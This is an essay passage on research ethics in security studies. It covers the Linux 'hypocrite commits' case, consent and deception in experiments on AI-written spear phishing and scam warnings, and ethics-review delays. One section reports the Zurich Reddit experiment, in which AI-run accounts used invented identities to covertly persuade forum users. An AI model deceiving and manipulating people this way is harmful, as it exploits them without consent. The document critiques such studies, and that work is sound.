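Computer security's best-known dispute over the definition of a human subject arose from the Linux kernel experiment that prompted conferences to set up ethics committees. Programmers email proposed changes to the kernel, called patches, to its maintainers, who decide what to accept. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tried to get the maintainers to accept security flaws disguised as repairs. Wu and Lu called these patches "hypocrite commits".

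Wu and Lu (2020) explain in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that they used an automated tool to find three places where the kernel's code was one condition short of a vulnerability. They wrote three patches, each changing fewer than five lines, that fixed minor bugs but also added the missing condition. When a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they would immediately point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch, and send a correct one.

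They didn't ask the maintainers for permission. In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), they and a colleague explained that maintainers who knew about the study would have watched for the patches. Machek (2021), in *Re*, a message to the kernel developers' mailing list, quotes a timeline of five patches that the researchers sent under false identities that month. One was unrelated to the study. Another turned out to be a valid repair, which the maintainers accepted. The other three contained bugs and didn't get into the kernel.

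The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the four leading security conferences, accepted the paper. In a statement on the case, the programme committee, IEEE S&P (2021), said the reviewers' scores had put it in the top 5% of submissions. One committee member had briefly raised a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed it up. In November Lu posted the abstract on Twitter, and people objected. Sarah Jamie Lewis and others complained to the conference's chairs in a letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, that the researchers had apparently experimented on open source developers as human subjects.

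Wu and Lu hadn't consulted their university's ethics board before the experiment. The chairs sent them to the board and kept the paper after the board found that the experiment involved no human subjects.

Wu and Lu had also thought that their study did not involve human subjects. They argued that they were studying how the community handles patches rather than how individuals behave, and that they had collected no personal information. The second point does little to support their view, because people can also become human subjects through interaction, and Wu and Lu had exchanged emails with maintainers and used the replies. The first is stronger, but the experiment measured whether the person reading a patch would notice a planted bug, which seems to be at least partly information about that person.

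Wu and Lu also described the board's letter as an exemption, which is a different finding because an exempt study does have human subjects. Their study would have had trouble qualifying for an exemption, since the maintainers hadn't agreed to take part or to be deceived.

The dispute grew much bigger in April 2021, when the same research group sent the kernel more patches for a separate project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, reacted angrily, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*. Linux banned the whole university from contributing. In the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021), the computer science department announced on April 21 that it had suspended the research and would investigate how it had been approved. Developers re-examined the group's earlier work, including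 190 patches sent for other projects. Machek, himself a kernel developer, pointed out that the researchers had deceived nobody in 2021, although Linux developers were still accusing them of bad faith, and asked whether the developers owed them an apology too.

On April 26, Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper. They wrote that they should have worked with the kernel's developers from the start, and that they didn't want other researchers to copy their method. The conference chairs had been preparing a vote on whether to retract the paper.

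By then the programme committee had examined the case in detail and concluded that Wu and Lu had given the board too little information about the experiment. It also criticised the deception, the lack of debriefing and the risk of putting bugs into critical software. Its members never agreed on whether the maintainers were human subjects, but they were sure the study had violated the autonomy of people it affected. They thought a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative and much safer. The paper's evidence was also weak, since the maintainers had rejected the three bad patches for reasons not necessarily connected with the bugs.

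People disagree about how much harm the study did. Wu and Lu admitted that they had wasted maintainers' time. In a comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), someone who had complained to the conference said the wasted time was a harm that made the experiment unethical without consent. Another reader thought that comparing a bad patch to medical experiments on people trivialised those experiments. The second reader seems right about the scale of the harm, but the Common Rule also covers minor harm, which is why it has exemptions and expedited review.

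A recommendation like SACHRP's might not have changed the outcome, because an ethics board considers non-subjects only while it reviews a study that has subjects, and this board had found none. If one of the bugs had reached a public release, it could have exposed a huge number of Linux users. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board proposed a guide for researchers. Under the Linux kernel's documentation, people who send patches from research should now explain what problem they found, how they found it and what tools they used.

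### Animals

A separate body, the animal care committee, reviews research on animals. Two sets of US rules determine which animals it must consider. The Animal Welfare Act, a federal law from 1966, covers warm-blooded animals such as dogs, monkeys and rabbits, whether or not the research has federal funding. It excludes fish, reptiles, and rats, mice and birds bred for research. The Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, applies a broader policy to research it funds, covering all live vertebrates, including rats, mice and fish. A privately funded laboratory that uses only mice bred for research may therefore have no federal duty to set up a committee, although some do so anyway.

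Committees rely on three principles that the British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch published in 1959. Replacement means using alternatives to animals, such as cell cultures or computer models, where possible. Reduction means using as few animals as will give a reliable answer. Refinement means changing the procedure so that the animals suffer less, for instance by giving better pain relief.

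An animal can't consent to research, so the committee judges whether using it is necessary. Researchers have to justify using animals, the species they chose and the number they need. If a procedure could cause more than slight or momentary pain, US rules also require them to look for alternatives and describe the search. This protects animals less than consent protects people, who can refuse to join a study however valuable it is.

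Security researchers rarely deal with these committees. They are most likely to do so when they study implanted medical devices, such as pacemakers, insulin pumps and brain stimulators, which often accept instructions by radio. Even then, they can usually work without animals. In 2008 Daniel Halperin and colleagues showed that an attacker could reprogram an implantable defibrillator, a device that shocks the heart back into rhythm. They demonstrated this on a defibrillator that wasn't inside a patient. To test whether a warning device they had designed would work inside the body, they placed it in bacon and ground beef.

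Live animals would be useful mainly for finding out how a body reacts to a malicious command, for example when an attacker changes the signals from a brain stimulator. A committee would ask whether the researchers could learn this from existing medical studies, and often they could. Its approval would cover only the treatment of the animals, so the researchers would still have to decide whether to publish the attack.

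## How consent and deception rules change attack experiments on people

The easiest way for the email team to satisfy an ethics board is to tell its volunteers that some of the emails are fraudulent. But people behave differently once they know a study is about an attack, as Johnson and colleagues pointed out.

Warning participants about fraud can make them better at telling it from ordinary mail. It can also make them suspicious of all mail, which also raises the number of fakes they catch, so the two effects are hard to separate. Experiments add to the suspicion because they usually contain far more fraud than an inbox does. Hiding the study's purpose avoids much of this problem, but then people take part in something they haven't fully agreed to.

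### Three tests of AI-written spear phishing

Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one target, for example an email that mentions the person's current project. Three research groups have tested AI-written spear phishing on people, and they told participants different amounts about the study. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues told participants to expect marketing emails (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, 2024). Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh had people rate screenshots of emails without telling them that the study was about AI-written phishing (*Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, 2026). Francia, Hansen and colleagues told people that every message was simulated spear phishing (*Engineered Persuasion*, 2026).

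| Study | Participants | What the researchers recorded | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 people, mostly at universities | Clicks on links in emails sent to them | 12% clicked in an ordinary phishing email, 54% in one by human experts, 54% in one by AI, and 56% in one by AI with human corrections |
| Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues | 70 online workers | Ratings of screenshots | Average suspicion of 2.75 out of 5 for AI-written phishing and 4.44 for real phishing |
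| Francia and colleagues | 180 working adults | Ratings, and what people said they would do | 31.9% would open the link when the email named only their workplace, and 43.0% when it also used their name, job, duties, a coworker and a project |

Only Heiding and colleagues observed what people did. Participants gave their university and field when they signed up. An AI tool then searched the web for information about each person in the two AI groups and wrote them an email with a link that recorded clicks. The sign-up form didn't mention phishing or the tracking, because the researchers thought mentioning either would make people suspicious and skew the results. An ethics board approved this, and afterwards everyone received a full explanation and advice on protecting themselves.

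The click rates are the closest of the three results to real behaviour, but they may not apply to most victims. Participants had signed up to receive emails, so they may have been unusually willing to open one from a stranger. A click alone also may not cause a loss, since a phishing victim often still has to type in a password. The study used models from 2024, so its results are weak evidence of what attackers can do with current ones.

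Heiding and colleagues suggest that the true rates could be higher, because only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity and the rest may not have read their email. But participants counted as active if they either clicked the link or claimed the study's gift card or donation, so calculating the rates from only those 60 would exaggerate the danger.

The human experts wrote one email, offering research work to students from any field, and sent it to everyone in their group. It did as well as the AI emails written for each person, so the results also don't show that individual tailoring helps.

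Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues used the public posts of 200 Instagram users to generate nearly 18,000 phishing emails, but sent none of them because sending phishing to its targets raised "substantial ethical concerns". In their rating study, each participant saw three phishing emails and two ordinary office emails, with links and identifying details removed. Half the participants saw AI-written phishing, and the other half saw phishing from an industry collection of real attacks.

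This design protected people well, but the participants judged emails tailored to strangers. A tailored email, such as one about a birthday, is most persuasive to the person it was written for. The study can therefore show that AI-written phishing looks more natural than much real phishing, but not how often the people targeted would fall for it.

Asking people to rate how suspicious an email is may itself make them more suspicious. Participants gave the ordinary office emails an average suspicion score of 3.11 in one group and 2.83 in the other. The group that saw AI-written phishing rated the ordinary emails as more suspicious than the attacks. The ordinary emails came from the archive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, so some may have looked odd. The comparison between the two kinds of phishing is still useful because both groups answered the same questions, but the scores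 don't show how suspicious people are of their own mail.

Openness let Francia and colleagues collect real details about participants' jobs, including a coworker's first name and a shared project, which a language model used to write eight emails for each person. Testing the same emails covertly would have meant sending deceptive messages about real colleagues into real workplaces. Average convincingness rose from 56.6 out of 100 with the least detail to 64.3 with the most. Participants' explanations showed why detail sometimes backfires. One dismissed an email that mentioned lesson plans because they never write any.

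In 36.9% of responses, participants said they would open the link, although they knew that every message was simulated phishing. Presumably many answered as if they didn't know. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of real clicking, as Francia and colleagues acknowledge. The increase from one level of detail to the next is more informative, provided that participants imagined each situation equally well. The study also included no genuine emails, so it can't show whether people can tell them from phishing.

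### How many people a study needs

Suppose the email team wants to know whether its AI-written emails get more clicks than ordinary phishing, and it expects rates of 20% and 12%. It accepts a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, called the significance level. It also wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, called the power. A standard formula gives the number of people it needs:

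people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two click rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. With click rates of 0.12 and 0.20, 7.84 × 0.2656 ÷ 0.0064 rounds up to 326 people per group, so the team has to recruit 652 people in total.

Detecting larger differences takes fewer people. By the same formula, 16 people per group are enough to tell 12% from 54%, so the groups of about 25 that Heiding and colleagues used were large enough to show that AI-written emails beat ordinary phishing, but not that AI was as good as human experts. A study with two groups of 25 can reliably detect only gaps of about 35 percentage points or more, so either AI or the experts could have been much better without the experiment showing it.

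Warning people can increase the number of participants an experiment needs. If a warning halved the two groups' click rates from 12% and 20% to 6% and 10%, the team would need about 720 people per group to detect the difference, more than twice as many as without the warning. Researchers can offset some of this increase by showing each person several emails and comparing that person's answers with one another, as Francia and colleagues did.

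Field experiments can reach many more people. In one described by Francia and colleagues, Czybik and colleagues sent AI-written spear phishing emails to around 7,700 recipients and measured clicks. An employer that already sends test emails could run a similar experiment within its normal staff training by randomly assigning employees different lessons and comparing how often they later click. Employees would know that tests happen but not which emails are tests, which is closer to ordinary life than being warned in a laboratory. They would also find it harder to refuse than paid volunteers would.

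### Testing scam warnings on people who expect a scam

Consent also affects tests of defences. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on Korean police records of voice phishing (telephone fraud) calls in which scammers posed as prosecutors. The model warns the person on the phone by predicting what the scammer will say next.

To test it, the researchers recruited 98 adults. Eight took part in preliminary work, and the other 90 were split into three groups of 30. Each group heard the same fake prosecutor deliver 40 lines in five stages. The first group received no alerts, the second received one alert when the caller asked for bank details, and the third saw predictions of the caller's next lines throughout. After each stage, participants rated the caller from 1 to 7, where 1 to 3 meant an investigator, 4 meant unsure and 5 to 7 meant a scammer.

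Kim and colleagues considered it unethical to make realistic scam calls to unsuspecting people, so they told everyone beforehand that the call might be fraudulent. Even the group without alerts gave an average suspicion rating of 5.07 after the first stage. Without an unwarned group for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of that suspicion came from the announcement. High starting suspicion also leaves less room for the alerts to increase it.

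| Stage of the call | No alerts | Single alert | Continuous predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller asks for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Caller announces a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that continuous predictions work better than a single alert, but their results are stronger evidence that either kind of alert works better than none. At the last stage, the two alert groups differed by only 0.10 points, while both scored more than a point above the group without alerts.

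The experiment also couldn't reproduce the fear that makes these scams work. Average anxiety stayed slightly below the neutral point throughout the call, and the researchers say ethical limits kept them from measuring emotions fully. Someone who believes they are about to be arrested may not look at their screen at all.

The experiment also can't show whether the alerts would make people hang up on real officials, because no participant heard a call from a genuine prosecutor. Consent doesn't explain this weakness, since the researchers could have added such a call without deceiving anyone further.

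### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Their AI-run accounts posted more than a thousand comments. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the accounts' invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. iAfrica reports that the researchers falsely told the AI in its instructions that the forum's users had given informed consent.

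The university's ethics board reviewed the experiment in 2024 as one of four studies in a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation, a spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025). The board advised that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. But unlike an American board working under the Common Rule, it couldn't require them, and the researchers didn't follow its advice.

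The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment. They apologised for breaking the ban on AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules", according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. The moderators informed members on April 26, 2025, and complained to the university. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was making formal legal demands.

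Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning as ethics committee moves to stricter review* (2025) reports that the university formally warned the lead researcher and planned a stricter review process. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

A draft reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often people marked their view as changed. This is weak evidence about persuasion in general, because members of this forum ask strangers to challenge their views. The draft also reported that users had never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. But Reddit's automatic filters eventually hid 21 of the 34 accounts from other users, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. Members couldn't object to comments that were hidden from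 them, so the lack of complaints may be weak evidence about whether they could recognise AI.

The secrecy therefore produced a result that the researchers felt unable to publish and that outsiders can't properly check. The researchers deceived forum members, and defenders learned little from the experiment. The moderators were open to research and had helped more than a dozen earlier teams. They also considered an OpenAI experiment acceptable because it used an offline archive of the forum, so no bot argued with unsuspecting members.

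### Why consent limits the sharing of faces, voices and typing records

In many studies, researchers can protect participants by removing names before sharing the data. This doesn't work well for faces and voices, because the features that identify someone are often the ones being studied, and people can't replace a face or voice after a leak as they would a password. Typing records are also hard to anonymise, because they may contain private messages and the rhythm of the keystrokes can help identify the person even without the words.

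Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Turn Your Face Into An Attack Surface*, which studies a new way to spy on people in video calls. A computer screen casts light on the user's face, and different parts of the face reflect different parts of the screen. Their program isolates the face in the video, sharpens it and works out which application is open. In tests with 24 volunteers and 28 applications, it was right 99.32% of the time.

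The volunteers answered twelve consent questions. They agreed to the recording and to the use of small, low-resolution images in the paper. They also acknowledged that the group would not publish the full videos or use their images for other purposes without permission. The group kept the full dataset private and released a sample from one participant, who had specifically agreed to it.

The group did publish its code and trained models, so an eavesdropper can get a working attack. But someone developing a defence has only one person's face to test it on. Outsiders can use that sample to confirm that the program runs, but not that it is equally accurate for people with different faces. The danger is limited, because the attack's accuracy fell to about 18% when participants used a skin-smoothing filter and to about 15% when they had a second screen.

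None of the twelve questions mentions the release of models trained on the volunteers' faces. This omission probably matters little for a program that only recognises applications, but it would matter much more for a model that can imitate the voices it learned from. Researchers who build such a model should ask volunteers separately about releasing it.

Some researchers can avoid the problem by replacing the identifying material. Kim and colleagues used transcripts of real scam calls, with personal details removed, and had actors record the lines for their experiment. This works well for studying what scammers say, but it would be less useful for testing whether people can recognise a cloned copy of a relative's voice, which requires the relative's voice.

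Consent may also come with a right to withdraw, which is hard to honour once data is public because researchers cannot delete copies of a video that other people have downloaded. Francia and colleagues plan to delete their identifiable records by the end of May 2028, and after that nobody will be able to repeat the parts of the analysis that depend on them. They also caution that OpenAI, whose model wrote the emails, may have kept participants' workplace details in its logs for up to 30 days. A consent form should therefore name the companies that will process the data as well as the researchers who will keep it.

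Researchers who later want to share more data often can't ask participants for permission, because they deleted the participants' names to protect them. It is better to ask for each permission separately at the start. A volunteer might agree to take part and to let approved researchers see the recording, but refuse to have it published.

### Deception with a later explanation

The main argument for deception is that some questions can't be studied experimentally without it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on whether people respond differently to AI than to other people. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as the best time of day to exercise, with what they believed was either a chatbot or a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Participants argued less and were persuaded more when they thought they were talking to AI. If real people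 had written the replies for one group, the researchers couldn't have told whether the difference came from participants' beliefs or from the quality of the arguments.

Open experiments can also misrepresent a danger. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 participants. Some used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert arguments shifted opinion by 1 percentage point over eight weeks, and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

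Kalla concludes that experiments using open persuasion probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into such conversations. Concealment alone doesn't explain the gap, since the hidden arguments appeared only when the subject arose naturally. In a phishing experiment, warning participants could easily have the opposite effect, making an attack look less dangerous than it is. In both cases, a defender who relied only on open experiments could prepare for the wrong threat.

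Supporters of deception can add that the harm is often small and that researchers can correct it by debriefing participants, which means giving them a full explanation afterwards. Some evidence suggests that corrections work. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories in experiments with 3,996 Americans. The models could strengthen people's belief in a conspiracy theory, but later corrections reversed the effect.

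A correction can only help people the researchers can reach. Costello and colleagues knew who their participants were, but anyone who visited the forum could read the Zurich team's comments. Correcting a false belief also doesn't undo the embarrassment of falling for a fake email, or the distress of confiding in an invented assault survivor. And people who might have refused to take part can't refuse after the fact.

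Deception can also damage later research and ordinary security. Someone who learns that a convincing email was part of a study may distrust the next genuine one, or look for tricks in the next study they join. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Zurich experiment unethical and say the researchers failed people they may have manipulated. A forum that has been deceived may be less willing to help the next team, even one that asks first.

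Deception is easiest to justify when researchers need to observe behaviour, the possible harm is brief, and they can contact every participant afterwards. Heiding and colleagues largely met these conditions, though their participants hadn't agreed to receive phishing. The Zurich team didn't meet them, because its experiment involved people who had never joined a study and used emotional stories whose effects a later explanation couldn't fully undo.

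The email team can get most of what it needs with less deception than either. It could recruit people for a six-month study of how they use email and tell them that the researchers may mislead them about the purpose of some messages. It could then send a few test emails weeks later, when most participants have stopped watching for them. Volunteers may be more trusting or more curious than most people, and some will stay alert, so the click rates won't match those of real targets. But every participant will have agreed to some deception in advance, and the team will know whom to debrief.

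The test emails should never ask for real passwords. The team can test most of its phishing emails openly, by having volunteers rate them, and send only a few to people's inboxes. Comparing ratings with clicks for the emails tested both ways would show how well the ratings predict clicks. If they predict clicks well, later teams will have less reason to deceive anyone.

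## Whether ethics review slows defenders more than attackers

A fraudster can test a new phishing email immediately by sending it, while a research team must apply to its ethics board and wait for approval before sending the same email to a single volunteer. This difference might suggest that ethics review makes the public less safe, because it delays defenders but not criminals.

That conclusion holds only if protecting people from AI-assisted attacks requires data about people, and if review deprives researchers of time, money or access that they can't easily spare. Criminals would also have to avoid this burden, which they obviously do, and companies would have to avoid much of it. Finally, the studies delayed or prevented by review must be ones that would have improved defences.

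### How much defence work needs people

Most published security research has no human subjects. A team that finds a flaw in a mail server, for example, usually has nothing for an ethics board to review. Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024 and found that 116, or about 10%, involved human subjects. The share was 16% at USENIX Security and 4% at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS).

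The share is probably higher in research on fraud, but even there it depends on the defence. Developers can train an email filter on old emails without recruiting anybody, but they need participants to find out whether a warning on a phone screen makes people hang up on a scammer. The claim about data is therefore strongest for warnings, staff training and estimates of how often people fall for an attack, and much weaker for filters and the safeguards inside AI models.

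A strict reading of the rules could require ethics review for more defence work. In 2008 Garfinkel argued that a researcher testing a new spam filter on his own inbox would need approval, because his friends and colleagues hadn't written to him in order to take part in an experiment. Garfinkel thought the developer of an anti-phishing toolbar that sent back one anonymised report a day would need approval too, since she would be recruiting users and could see their network addresses. He admitted that the inbox case "seems silly", and warned that a strict interpretation could "stymie security research".

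He wanted broader exemptions that researchers could apply without going to a board. The Common Rule has since moved a little in that direction by adding an exemption for harmless behavioural interventions, though researchers still usually can't decide for themselves that it applies.

Garfinkel also gave reasons to worry less. He thought boards would properly approve both projects through expedited review, which took days at many organisations, and that writing the plan down might help a researcher notice ways to reduce its effect on participants.

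### How long approval takes

One of the 24 researchers Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed said that waiting "like three months" for a board's reply was a common problem. In *Institutional Review Boards and Your Research* (2010), Garfinkel and Cranor had already described two or three months as typical of many boards, and they knew of one that had taken more than a year to decide on a computer science application.

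Delays in ethics review can damage a defence study. Researchers at one university planned to observe over several weeks how its members responded to simulated phishing. The understaffed ethics board took two months longer than expected, and the researchers had to shorten the study because part of it would have fallen in the winter break, when few people were on campus. At Indiana University, researchers planned to send test phishing emails at the beginning of a semester, but approval delays pushed the emails back to just before exams, and many recipients complained about the timing.

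Several US institutions now publish their approval times. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) covers its medical campus. Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* (2025) compares the university's times with national medians from the organisation that accredits review programmes. UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Texas, publishes monthly figures, and the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai publishes annual figures in its *ISMMS 2024 Annual Dashboard Report*.

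| Board | Period | Exempt | Expedited | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston University | Third quarter of 2026 | 7 | 5 | 22 |
| Indiana University | First three quarters of fiscal 2025 | 9–13 | 17–22.5 | 14–39 |
| UT Southwestern | December 2023 to December 2024 | 9–25 | 24–51 | 38–85 |
| Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai | 2024 | Not given | 62 | 59 |
| US accreditor's national median | 2022 | 10 | 18 | 42 |

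The figures are median days from submission to final decision. Ranges in the table run from the lowest quarterly or monthly median to the highest.

Most studies take the faster routes. About 75% of the new studies that researchers submitted to Indiana University in those three quarters were exempt, and about 6% needed the full board. *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, shows a similar split of 67% exempt and 3% full board. Exempt and expedited studies there took an average of 12.5 business days together.

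Three months is a long wait by these standards, but at least one expedited study at Boston University took 108 days. Times also vary a lot within one institution. The expedited median at Mount Sinai rose from 42 days to 62 in a year. At Virginia Commonwealth University, the monthly median for exempt and expedited studies fell from 43 days in January to 18 in March (*HRPP Metrics for January*, 2026). A researcher can't plan a study around the median if the actual wait could be several times as long.

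None of these boards reports security studies separately, and several mainly serve medical schools. A board that approves a routine patient survey in a week may take much longer over an experiment that clones people's voices. The boards also measure review time between different points. According to the University of Minnesota's *IRB Performance & Metrics* (2026), the accreditor changed its definition starting with the 2024 figures, and now measures from submission to final approval. None of the figures includes the weeks a researcher spends writing the application.

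### Whether AI moves too fast for a board

A three-month delay matters more in AI research than in most fields. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and its first GPT-6 models later that year. If the email team had written its phishing emails with GPT-5.5, waited three months for approval and then run a six-month study, it would have reported on nine-month-old emails from a superseded model.

The team doesn't have to work in that order, though. It could ask the board to approve how it will treat volunteers and what kinds of email it will send, then write the emails with the newest model once it has approval. If the board wanted to hear about a new model, the team could submit an amendment. Indiana University approved amendments in a median of two to five days. Changing the model would be a small amendment if the new emails were of the same kind, but a more serious one if the new model could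 also telephone the volunteers.

Publication can delay results longer than ethics approval does, since the USENIX embargo can last about seven months. A team that wants to warn defenders quickly would often save more time by sharing its results early than by skipping a two-week review. The review delay still matters because it comes before anyone has results to share.

Boards can also work faster when they have a strong reason to. *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands* compares 28 pandemic studies with 443 ordinary medical studies from the year before. The median time from complete submission to a decision was 10.5 days for the pandemic studies and 98 days for the others. This shows that long waits are avoidable, although the committees were responding to a national emergency. A board might not see a new kind of telephone fraud as equally urgent, and giving some studies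 priority could slow the rest.

### When the board is missing or lacks expertise

Some researchers have no ethics board and would welcome even a slow one. Among the 2024 papers, 99 of the 116 with human subjects mentioned board review, and 9 papers reported that the researchers had wanted review but had no access to it. One person Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed had no board and could not afford an outside one.

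The problem looks much larger in China. In *Ethics in Security Research*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues surveyed 248 people working in security, about 92% of them in China. Only 16.1% had a board of any kind at their institution, and 6.0% had one that could advise on security research.

A researcher without an ethics board has no approval to wait for, but may have trouble publishing. From 2022 the Internet Measurement Conference, a leading venue for research on how the internet behaves, asked for documents showing that studies with human subjects had been approved or exempted. Authors with no board had to explain how their work met the ethical principles of the conference's sponsor. Reviewers had challenged the ethics of work by 43 of the survey respondents. A researcher who gets no advice at the start may therefore spend a year on a study that reviewers reject on ethical grounds.

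Even researchers who have an ethics board may get little useful advice from it. *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (Amin, Athar and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 members of a research group in the European Union that studies internet traffic and scans networks. Several found review slow. One project went through three submissions, and its approvals lasted only four or six months before the researchers received continuing permission. Another interviewee had dealt with a board set up for a medical faculty, which had no computer scientists and, the interviewee said, "no idea what we were talking about".

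Boards that lack expertise can also be too lenient. The standard example is a 2015 study by Burnett and Feamster that used people's browsers to test whether governments were blocking certain websites. Their board raised no objection, although the study could have made people in repressive countries appear to visit forbidden sites. *Human Factors in Security Research (2021)* attributes the decision mainly to the board's unfamiliarity with this kind of work. One of the people Amin and colleagues interviewed had never seen a board take a strong stance on ethics. If that is typical, boards take up researchers' time but seldom forbid their studies.

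Published papers can't show how often ethics boards refuse studies, because a blocked study would rarely become a paper. Zhang and colleagues also searched 6,078 papers from 2003 to 2021 and found 247 whose authors had approached a board or similar office. The authors got approval in 205 cases, and in another 35 they learned that their work didn't involve human subjects.

Ethics review can also slow defenders who want to study other defenders. *Lessons Learnt from Expert-Centred Studies (2025)* concerns research on immersive technology for forensic investigators. For one study at a university, the researchers needed approval from a police ethics committee because the participants worked for the police. They also worked with a forensic medicine institute that wasn't used to reviewing such research and had no fast route for it. A team testing a fraud-detection tool on police officers could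 face the same delay. It would get its answer much sooner by testing students, but might learn little about how police would use the tool.

### What researchers get from review

The interviewee who complained of three-month waits also found boards useful, because they sometimes recommend improvements or ask for something the team hadn't thought of. Other interviewees liked sharing responsibility for a difficult decision. These benefits are hard to weigh against a delay, because nobody counts the harm that a better design prevented.

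Garfinkel and Cranor also blamed researchers for part of the delay. Many computer scientists had no training in planning experiments, and their applications stalled because they hadn't explained which data they would collect or how they would protect it. A team has to make those decisions anyway, so some of the time researchers attribute to the board is spent designing the study.

Garfinkel and Cranor proposed a website where researchers would answer questions about their plan. Those who qualified for an exemption could start at once, and the board would check their answers later. This would have removed most of the wait for the safest studies but helped less with covert experiments, which a person usually has to judge beforehand.

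Researchers who go through ethics review seem fairly content with how long it takes, at least at one institution. Boston University asked researchers about 92 studies that received a decision in the first half of 2026, and in 91% of the responses they described the review time as acceptable. The survey didn't include anyone who had given up before a decision.

### Delays that would remain without boards

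Researchers often face privacy law, platform rules and ethics review at the same time, and may blame the ethics board for all three. Another of Garfinkel and Cranor's studies started three months late because a board asked university lawyers whether the study would break state wiretap law. A more experienced board might have got an answer sooner, but researchers who skipped the board would still have had to answer the legal question or risk committing a crime.

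In Europe, much of the paperwork comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Of the 1,154 papers from 2024, 56 mentioned complying with laws, often the GDPR. Amin and colleagues found that some researchers were unsure which laws applied to their scans. One had unintentionally contacted a server that law enforcement was watching, which led to questions at the university. The matter was easier to resolve because the researcher had told the institution about the project beforehand.

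Platforms also set their own rules. The Zurich researchers broke a Reddit forum's ban on AI-generated comments, which no ethics board could have waived. Even without an ethics board, the email team would still be bound by the terms of the company whose model writes its emails.

Published times don't separate these causes. Boston University only splits each wait into time with the board's office and time with the researcher. For full-board studies, the board accounted for most of the wait at that stage, with a median of 21 days compared with one day for the researcher. But at least one expedited study spent 101 days with the researcher. In the Dutch figures for ordinary medical research, the committees accounted for a median of 50 days, compared with a total of 98.

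### Criminals, companies and universities

Criminals face no ethics review, but this is a small part of their advantage, because they also ignore consent, privacy law and the laws against fraud. If a university abolished its ethics board, its researchers still couldn't steal people's savings to test a scam. The effect of review is clearer when defence work with review is compared with defence work without it, and review often adds a few weeks.

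Within universities, ethics review slows studies of people, whether they help attackers or defenders. A team that sends AI-written phishing messages to people needs approval, and so does a team that tests a warning against them. The attack study may well face a harder review, since it is more likely to involve deception. Researchers usually need no approval to attack a chatbot or to build a better safeguard for it.

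Companies are a more serious comparison. An industry researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that academics tend to be "overly cautious" while industry tends to be "dramatically under-cautious". Another interviewee said companies don't usually have an ethics department to consult. That interviewee's company was working with university researchers, who took the project to their own board.

*Phishing in Organizations (2021)* is an example of what companies can do with less review. The head of information security at a large company initiated and approved the study. Employees knew the company ran phishing exercises, but nobody asked for their consent to this study or debriefed them afterwards. The company recorded who clicked, who took dangerous actions and who reported the emails. It didn't record the passwords employees typed, and it gave the researchers anonymised data.

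The company was also a defender, so its lighter review helped defence work. This weakens the claim that ethics review slows defenders as a whole. Review may instead move some studies from universities to companies, which can test a new warning on their own staff or customers without waiting for an ethics board.

That also has drawbacks. A company can choose questions that suit its products, and may decide not to publish the answers. Outsiders then can't check the results, and small organisations that could never run such a study don't learn from it. The university researchers in this case got data that would have been difficult to collect on campus, but only because the company was willing to share it.

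### What the lost studies would have achieved

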